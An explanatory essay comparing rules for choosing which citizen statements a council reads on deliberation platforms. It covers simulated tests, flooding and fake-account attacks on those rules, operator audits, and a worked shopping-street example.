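How much each of these links counts depends on the settings a and b and on the link's own weight. Suppose a town is voting on the weekend closure, and the leading objection, that shops need deliveries, has 30 endorsements. A reply suggesting that vans could come before ten has 12 endorsements. With b at one half and the link at full weight, the reply also gets half of the objection's 30, so it scores 12 + 15 = 27. A statement that the closure would be a good time to fix the kerb has five endorsements and no links, so it scores five. Ewa can check every number in this result, though she may not like it.

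### Testing the rule on simulated voters

Syed and colleagues tested the rule in about 17,000 simulated votes on questions such as whether to introduce a basic income. In the standard version, 1,000 software agents vote one after another. Each has a fixed opinion and sees up to 20 statements per side. Half the agents then endorse one of those statements, a tenth write their own, and the rest vote without giving a reason. Every statement has labels for the reasons it contains, from a list of 30 per side. The labels are only for measuring results, and the rule can't use them.

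The main measure, completeness, is the share of each side's reasons that a voter's slate contains. The rule averaged 0.806, while a comparison method that uses the labels to pick statements covering as many reasons as possible reached 0.837. The gap is 0.031 in the detailed results but 0.035 in the paper's abstract. Most of the reasons missing from voters' slates were missing because nobody had written them yet.

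An earlier version of the simulator shows how much this depends on timing. In *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator*, Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues (2026) found that when only 2 per cent of agents wrote statements, all 60 reasons typically appeared only after about 800 of the 1,000 agents had voted. When 30 per cent wrote statements, all 60 appeared after about 150 had voted. A council could avoid much of this problem by collecting statements before opening the vote.

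The more awkward result for Syed and colleagues was that a random slate did about as well as their rule. There were only about 50 statements per side, and every one gave genuine reasons, so almost any 20 covered most of them. The rule did better when the researchers looked at the order of statements or added submissions without valid reasons:

| Completeness | Published rule | Random slate |
|---|---|---|
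| Full slate, all statements give valid reasons | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| First five statements only | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Full slate, 70% of new statements give no valid reason for their side | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Full slate, a quarter of voters flood the debate | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| First five statements, a quarter of voters flood the debate | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The rule's slates also had more endorsements from other voters, with 76 per cent of the maximum possible for 20 statements, compared with 49 per cent for random slates.

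In the flooding attack, every account belongs to a real, verified person. The members of a coalition all write statements that give the same two reasons, then link their statements to the most popular ones. This works very well if links have full weight. A statement with one endorsement can link to a popular statement with 40 endorsements and score 1 + 20 = 21.

To defend against this, Syed and colleagues multiply the bonus for a link by the number of people who have asserted it, divided by the number who have voted on that side. If one person asserts the link and 80 have voted, the bonus falls from 20 to 0.25. The coalition can raise the bonus by having more members assert the same link, but it then has fewer separate statements to fill the slate. In the simulations, coordinating this way did less damage than members acting alone.

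According to the abstract, a coalition of a quarter of the voters cuts completeness from 0.81 to 0.34 without the defence and to 0.44 with it. The paper's detailed results for the same coalition size are lower, at about 0.22 and 0.37, and the earlier simulator gave about 0.34 and 0.46. The defence helps in all three sets of figures, but even with it, voters miss more than half the reasons.

The damage was also uneven across voters. With a coalition of 15 per cent and the defence in place, average completeness was still 0.52, but 58 per cent of voters saw fewer than half the reasons on at least one side.

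No humans took part in these tests. The agents never change their minds, get bored or stop reading partway through. They also endorse statements that resemble their own position, so they rarely endorse ones without reasons. In one test, statements without reasons averaged 1.4 endorsements, compared with 11.0 for statements with genuine reasons. The rule then amplifies this difference. Real people might well endorse a good slogan as readily as a good argument, and if they do, much of the rule's advantage would disappear.

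Syed and colleagues also assume that the platform has solved the problem of fake identities, and they did not test whether the rule disadvantages minorities. It could well do so, because a new statement with no endorsements and no links to endorsed ones scores zero, so few people will see it and have the chance to endorse it. A statement about the kerb would have a better chance of being selected in a random draw.

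### Should citizens be able to check the calculation?

Grossi has a related objection to using language models for the core work of a deliberation platform. Each output depends on so many hidden parameters that nobody could feasibly repeat the calculation, even if they knew the random numbers the model used. Grossi argues that a platform can't justify such a computation to its users, and that this could undermine the legitimacy of important decisions. Unless little is at stake, operators should perhaps prefer a simpler method, even if it does the job less well. Grossi still sees a role for models in tasks such as translation.

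Models may serve participants better. Most people in the Habermas Machine tests preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Syed and colleagues accept that result and still consider such a mediator unsuitable for a binding process. But a resident who struggles to write in English may get more from a model that can interpret her writing than from a formula whose result she could recompute. And without a model, officials who receive 64,600 responses will either read very few of them or hand the job to analysts.

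Those analysts wouldn't write the same summary twice from the same responses either, yet few people would call their first summary illegitimate for that reason. Readers can judge a summary by comparing it with the responses, whoever or whatever wrote it. So Grossi's argument seems too strong for summaries, provided that the responses are public and somebody has time to compare the summary with them.

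It is more convincing for rankings. If the kerb comes 40th, nobody can tell from the source texts whether it should have come fourth. The operator can justify that rank only by explaining the procedure, and "the model put it there" is a poor explanation. An expert with the right hardware could rerun an openly available model to check that the operator hadn't tampered with the output, but that still wouldn't explain the ranking. Most residents will never check the sums behind a published formula, but one journalist or losing campaigner can check them for everyone.

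The gap of about 0.03, which suggests that this kind of legibility sacrifices little, comes from a debate without attackers. When a quarter of the voters flooded the debate, the method that reads labels still covered every reason available at the time, while the published rule's completeness fell to 0.37. The flood works because software that can't read can't tell that 250 statements make the same point. However, the label-reading method achieved that coverage partly by choosing statements that hardly anyone had endorsed, and the simulation gave it perfectly accurate labels.

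One compromise is to use models before the selection instead of during it. Syed and colleagues would let a model suggest labels when someone submits a statement, let the author or anyone else dispute them, and use the labels only to evaluate slates. A council could go further and use the labels in a published formula to avoid repetition. That would break the rule against reading text, but a resident could still point to the label that counted against her statement and explain why it was wrong. Attackers could mislabel their own statements, so someone would have to settle disputes.

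### Who checks the operator?

A rule limits the operator only if the operator publishes it before the consultation opens and can't alter the data. On an ordinary server, residents have to trust that no endorsements or statements have gone missing. Syed and colleagues suggest that participants keep signed copies of the records on their own devices and calculate their slates there. This would make tampering harder, but some people would have incomplete copies and so see different scores. They have not tested the approach.

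An outside auditor could look for missing statements without asking every resident to run software. If the operator has wrongly removed 1 per cent of submissions, an auditor who checks 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. But the auditor needs a complete archive, including rejected statements and a record of what each participant saw. Polis's exported data lacks that record. For AI summaries, the archive would also have to include the drafts and prompts that the operator discarded.

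Audits can expose honest mistakes as well as manipulation. Fan and Yao checked their own system by labelling samples without seeing the software's answers. The language model had matched comments to obligations about as a person would, but another program was unreliable at distinguishing changes of wording from changes of substance. They corrected the labels before reporting their finding about organisations. An operator that audits itself has less reason to check so carefully, and an auditor who depends on the ministry for the next contract may be reluctant to find problems.

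Appeals help with individual cases that a sample would miss. Someone who sees that the software has filed her complaint about the kerb under "street furniture" can explain the mistake in a sentence. But she has to know about the mistake, and Polis operators reject statements without telling the people who wrote them. Appeals also take time. If 1 per cent of the Canadian responses had led to appeals of 15 minutes each, one official would have needed four weeks to handle them. People who already know the procedure are the most likely to appeal, so a trade association with a full-time policy officer might appeal far more often than Ewa would.

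These safeguards do little about a loaded question. A consultation could ask how to speed up the adoption of AI, which assumes that faster adoption is desirable, and still pass an audit of how the formula ranked the answers. A panel of residents chosen by lot could review the question and the opening statements before the consultation starts, and decide appeals once it is under way. Its members would have no career in the ministry to protect, and an interest group couldn't know in advance whom to win over. But they would depend on others for information, and if it came from the operator, they might approve whatever the operator gave them. They might also share the public's preference for hearing from homeowners.

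Letting users choose their own ranking reduces the operator's power over what they read. Under the rule that Syed and colleagues propose, someone who wants to see strong objections can give more weight to rebuttals, and someone worried about coordinated campaigns can turn on the defence against flooding. Everyone still works from the same public records, so two people can find out exactly why their slates differ. But most people will probably keep the default settings, just as most Habermolt users didn't revise what their agents had written, and the operator would still decide what those people see. The council also needs a slate, and somebody has to choose its settings.

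EU law already requires some of this from large commercial platforms. According to Syed and colleagues, the Digital Services Act obliges very large platforms to disclose the parameters of their recommender systems and to offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling users. They argue that a published rule with settings that users control would automatically satisfy these requirements. But the duties they describe apply to platforms far larger than a town's consultation website, and they are weaker than the seven criteria. A platform can disclose that it ranks posts by expected interest and recency without releasing the data needed to check where a particular post should have appeared. It can also offer a profiling-free feed that few people ever switch on.

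## How do the rules compare on one consultation?

In a hypothetical consultation, 1,000 residents take part, and the council will read five statements about its shopping street. The residents belong to four groups, and each group approves only its own statements. The one exception is a statement about benches, which half of every group approves.

| Concern | People who approve | Statements |
|---|---|---|
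| Closing the street at weekends | 560 | 25 |
| Access for deliveries | 240 | 4 |
| A night bus | 120 | 1 |
| The kerb that blocks wheelchairs | 80 | 1 |
| More benches | 500 (280 + 120 + 60 + 40) | 1 |

Real opinion is messier than this, and nobody judges all 32 statements. The case exaggerates the differences between the rules to make them easy to see.

### Four rules that use only approvals

Ranking by popularity gives all five places to the closure group, because each of its 25 statements has 560 approvals. The benches come next with 500. The 240 people who want deliveries are more than a fifth of participants but get no places, so the slate violates justified representation. The operator also has to choose which five of the 25 tied statements to show.

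If the operator fills one place at a time by harmonic score (1 for a person's first approved statement, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on), each statement would add this much to the total:

| Place | Another closure statement | Benches | Another deliveries statement | Bus | Kerb | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 | 500 | 240 | 120 | 80 | closure |
| 2 | 280 | 360 | 240 | 120 | 80 | benches |
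| 3 | 233.3 | – | 180 | 90 | 60 | closure |
| 4 | 163.3 | – | 180 | 90 | 60 | deliveries |
| 5 | 163.3 | – | 100 | 90 | 60 | closure |

For the second place, the 280 closure supporters who like the benches count half each, because they already have a statement on the slate. They contribute 140, and the 220 supporters from other groups bring the benches' total to 360. The final slate has three closure statements, the benches statement and one deliveries statement. No other set of five has a higher harmonic score.

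Coverage counts only people who don't yet approve of any selected statement. The closure adds 560 people, and deliveries then add 240, just ahead of the benches with 220. The bus adds 120 and the kerb 80. Everyone now has a statement they approve of, so no remaining statement would add anyone, and the rule doesn't determine the fifth place. If the operator fills it by popularity or harmonic score, the closure group gets a second statement, whereas bridging selects the benches.

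Bridging puts the benches first. Multiplying their approval rates in the four groups gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, while every other statement scores zero because at least one group rejects it completely. Something else then has to settle the other four places. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page from the non-profit behind Polis, explains that Polis adds 1 to the number of approvals in each group and 2 to the number of votes, so that groups with few votes don't produce extreme results. A closure statement then scores:

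561/562 × 1/242 × 1/122 × 1/82

The kerb statement scores 1/562 × 1/242 × 1/122 × 81/82. The closure statement's score has the same denominators, so the ratio of its score to the kerb's is 561 to 81. The other statements also rank by group size. An adjustment meant to handle missing votes therefore gives the four remaining places to the majority.

Platforms don't all measure bridging the same way. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) compare Polis's measure, which multiplies the groups' approval rates, with Remesh's, which takes the lowest rate. Suppose 60 people approve a statement in a town with groups of 70 and 30. Polis's measure is highest when 30 come from each group, and Remesh's is highest when 42 come from the larger group and 18 from the smaller. Both measures rank the benches first in this consultation.

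The choice of groups can matter more than the formula. Blair and colleagues applied their version of Polis's method to approval votes from France's 2007 presidential election. That method ranked the centrist François Bayrou, whom 47 per cent of voters approved, 11th of 12 candidates. Both of their own measures, which average over many ways of dividing the voters, ranked him first. The consultation in this section is an easy case for bridging because it has four distinct groups and the benches have equal support in each.

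### Two rules that use budgets

For quadratic voting, suppose everyone spreads 100 credits evenly over their own group's statements and spends nothing on the benches.

| Group | Credits per statement | Votes per person | Total votes per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | 4 | 2 | 560 × 2 = 1,120 |
| Deliveries | 25 | 5 | 240 × 5 = 1,200 |
| Bus | 100 | 10 | 120 × 10 = 1,200 |
| Kerb | 100 | 10 | 80 × 10 = 800 |

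The slate consists of the four statements about deliveries and the one about the bus. The closure group makes up 56 per cent of participants but gets none of its statements onto the slate, because it spreads its credits over too many of them.

Small changes in how people spend their credits would change this result. If the closure group ignored four of its 25 statements, each of the other 21 would get about 1,222 votes, and the group would take all five places. The benches have no votes only because the example assumes that nobody spends credits on them. If their 500 supporters spent as many credits on the benches as on each of their own group's statements, the benches would come first with about 1,793 votes, and the bus would lose its place.

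For vote-priced attention, suppose each person has 100 units and can use each unit for either attention now or one vote later. People in smaller groups put more units toward attention, perhaps because they expect to lose the vote anyway.

| Group | Units each person spends | Units per statement | Votes the group has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | 10 | 5,600 / 25 = 224 | 50,400 |
| Deliveries | 40 | 9,600 / 4 = 2,400 | 14,400 |
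| Bus | 60 | 7,200 | 4,800 |
| Kerb | 100 | 8,000 | 0 |

The statement about the kerb comes first and the one about the bus second. The four statements about deliveries tie for the other three places, so the operator has to draw lots. The kerb group gets the council's attention but has no say in the later vote, where the closure group's share rises from 56 to 72 per cent. That share would be 67 per cent if votes were the square root of the remaining units, as in Makridis's design.

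The spending figures are invented, but they have a limited effect on the slate. If everyone spent the same amount on attention, the bus would rank above the kerb, but each group would keep the same number of places. The closure group loses mainly because it divides its units among 25 statements.

The group could take the whole slate if each member spent 72 units, split equally among five statements. Each statement would then have 8,064 units, just ahead of the kerb. But the group would have only 15,680 votes left, against 19,200 for the deliveries and bus groups together, so it would lose its majority in the later vote. Vote-priced attention is meant to create this trade-off, which would give the majority a good reason to leave some places for others.

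### The slates side by side

Suppose an outsider wants the council to read an advertisement for a car wash, which no real participant supports. The outsider can create fake accounts, and each gets a full set of approvals, credits or units. The last two columns show how many accounts the outsider needs to win one place and to fill the slate with five such advertisements.

| Rule | Slate | People who approve something on it | Repeats | Fake accounts for one place | Fake accounts for all five |
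|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 5 closure | 560 | 4 | 561 | 561 |
| Harmonic score | 3 closure, benches, 1 deliveries | 900 | 2 | 164 | 2,801 |
| Coverage | closure, deliveries, bus, kerb, one place free | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 2,805 |
| Bridging, with Polis's adjustment | benches, 4 closure | 780 | 3 | 16 | 381 |
| Quadratic voting | 4 deliveries, bus | 360 | 3 | 121 | 269 |
| Vote-priced attention | kerb, bus, 3 deliveries | 440 | 2 | 25 | 401 |

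*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares popularity, bridging and proportional rules on answers from Remesh about protests. On the two most divisive questions, ranking by popularity represented people no better than choosing at random. Bridging did better, and proportional rules generally did best on very small slates, with fewer repeats than popularity or bridging. A repeat is a statement with exactly the same supporters as another statement on the slate, but the paper also counts statements with nearly the same supporters.

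That agrees with the order in the table, though many of the votes were Remesh's predictions. The researchers found the same pattern in data from a virtual UK citizens' assembly, where they had every vote. They didn't test quadratic voting or vote-priced attention, so the last two rows have no similar check.

The outsider needs the most accounts to take a single place under the popularity rule, 561, but those same accounts can take the other four places by approving four more statements. Under the harmonic score, 164 accounts are enough to displace the last closure statement, which adds only 163.3 to the score, but taking all five places requires 2,801 accounts.

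Under coverage, the outsider can win one place with a single account, because the fifth place is free and the advertisement adds one person. To win a second, the outsider would need 81 accounts for each of two advertisements, 162 in all, and would push out the kerb.

The bridging figures assume that the software keeps the same four groups and sorts the fake accounts into them as the outsider intends. With four fake accounts in each group, the advertisement scores 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625. A closure statement scores 565 on the same scale, including approvals from four fake accounts trying to blend in. Without Polis's adjustment, one fake account in each group would be enough for the advertisement to beat the closure statement, because any score above zero would do so.

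Under quadratic voting, 121 accounts cast 1,210 votes, just over the 1,200 needed. Under vote-priced attention, 25 accounts spend 2,500 units and beat the deliveries statements, which have 2,400 each.

Both figures depend on each new account receiving its own free budget. A single budget of 100, split among any number of accounts, would yield at most 100 units of attention or 100 whole votes, too few to win a place under either rule. The figures for the other four rules assume only that each new account can approve statements, which any account the platform accepts can do.

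The figures for quadratic voting and vote-priced attention also depend on how real participants spend. If the closure group concentrated its credits on five statements, the outsider would need 251 accounts under quadratic voting instead of 121. If everyone spent all 100 units on attention, the outsider would need 61 accounts under vote-priced attention instead of 25. So the table can't show that either rule is generally safer than the other.

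### Merging and splitting statements

An operator can change most of these slates without creating an account or altering a vote. Operators routinely tidy up statements, for good reasons. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* advises them to reject duplicates, which waste participants' time. It also advises them to reject any statement that contains two ideas and enter the parts separately, because otherwise nobody can tell which idea people agreed with. According to IdeaScale's *Merge or Unmerge Ideas*, moderators on that commercial platform can combine similar ideas into one "parent" idea that keeps the votes and comments, and can undo this later.

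It isn't always clear whether two statements are duplicates. The guidance for Polis gives the example of "We need better traffic management" and "Traffic management has been really bad". A resident who wants the council to stop managing traffic could agree with the second statement but not the first.

If the operator merged each group's statements into one, the 32 statements would become five. The slate has five places, so all six rules would select the same five statements.

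Merging only the closure statements has very different effects under different rules. The table shows how many places the group wins, leaving out the free place under coverage:

| Closure statements | Popularity | Harmonic score | Coverage | Bridging | Quadratic voting | Vote-priced attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
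| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under quadratic voting, the closure group goes from no places to all of them if an operator merges the 25 statements into five. Under popularity, the same merger changes nothing, but the group loses four places if the operator merges the five into one. In each case, the operator could truthfully say that the merged statements made the same point.

Splitting a statement can change the result just as much. Under vote-priced attention, the kerb group has 8,000 units and needs more than 2,400 per statement to be sure of a place. If the operator splits its statement into three, for example about the kerb's height, its position and the lack of a ramp, and the group divides its units evenly, each part gets 2,667 units and wins a place. If the operator splits it into four, each part gets 2,000 and they all lose. Under quadratic voting, splitting the bus statement in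 two leaves each half with about 849 votes, so a closure statement takes its place. Under bridging, an operator who wants the town to look united could split the bench statement into five, one for each proposed location. If half of every group approved each location, the council would read only about benches.

Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding a copy of an option doesn't change which of the others wins. Few well-known rules for choosing one winner from rankings meet this test, though the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, does. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) points out that copies harm a candidate when each voter names one favourite, but help under the Borda count, which gives candidates points for their position in each ranking.

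A slate needs a different test because a group may deserve more than one place. *COWPEA (Candidates Optimally Weighted in Proportional Election using Approval voting)* (2023) suggests that copying candidates shouldn't help or harm a faction, unless the faction had too few candidates to fill its proportional share. In this example, under the four rules that use only approvals, copies make no difference once the closure group has enough statements to fill every place it can win. Under the two rules with budgets, further copies can leave the group with no places.

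Copies can even change which disagreements a bridging rule tries to bridge. The measures that Blair and colleagues propose treat each statement as dividing the people who approve it from everyone else, then average over all these divisions. Here, 25 of the 32 statements divide closure supporters from the rest of the town. If those 25 were merged, only one of the remaining eight statements would do so. Blair and colleagues argue that contentious issues naturally attract more statements, and suggest giving less weight to platitudes and irrelevant statements. But a campaign could still make its dispute count for more by posting the same demand repeatedly.

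Real statements rarely have exactly the same supporters. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) examined near-copies in Scottish local elections, figure-skating scores and votes from small deliberative juries. With four or more options, every standard rule whose winner is unaffected by removing an exact copy can still change its winner when a near-copy is removed. But in the data, the more similar two options were, the less likely removing one was to change the winner. These results concern rankings and a single winner, but they suggest that merging true duplicates is much less risky than merging statements that only share a topic.

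Participants can also split and merge statements by choosing what to submit. *Project Submission Games in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) models a similar choice, in which people propose projects for public money and try to get as much as possible spent on their own. It assumes that voters' approval of one project doesn't depend on which others are available. That is reasonable for approval votes, but not when voters divide a budget of credits among statements, because each extra statement competes for the same credits. Under quadratic voting, the closure group would do best to agree on five statements before anyone voted, which an organised campaign could manage more easily than 560 strangers.

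Software could reduce the penalty for failing to coordinate. *Participatory Budgeting with Cumulative Votes* (Skowron, Szufa and colleagues, 2020) proposes a rule in which people divide a budget among projects, and each project's support is proportional to what they spend on it. When a project drops out, the software moves its supporters' money to other projects they backed. If everyone here spent their whole budget on their own group's statements, the closure group would have enough for 2.8 of the five places. As its weaker statements dropped out, their money would move to its remaining ones, and the group would be guaranteed at least two places however many statements it started with.

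An outside auditor could test the operator's choices by recalculating the slate without the mergers and splits. *Algorithms for Candidate Control in Greedy Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026) describes a related measure, the number of projects someone would have to remove to make a losing project win. Under the popularity rule, the operator would have to remove 21 statements to get the benches onto the slate and 27 to get the kerb onto it. An auditor who found that the operator had removed exactly 21 closure statements as duplicates would have good reason to read them and check that they were duplicates.

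Recalculating the slate wouldn't reveal every harmful merger. Suppose the operator merges "Fix the kerb that blocks wheelchairs" into "Improve the pavements" and transfers all its votes. The merged statement would do at least as well as the original under every rule, but the council would no longer read that some residents can't get into the shops.
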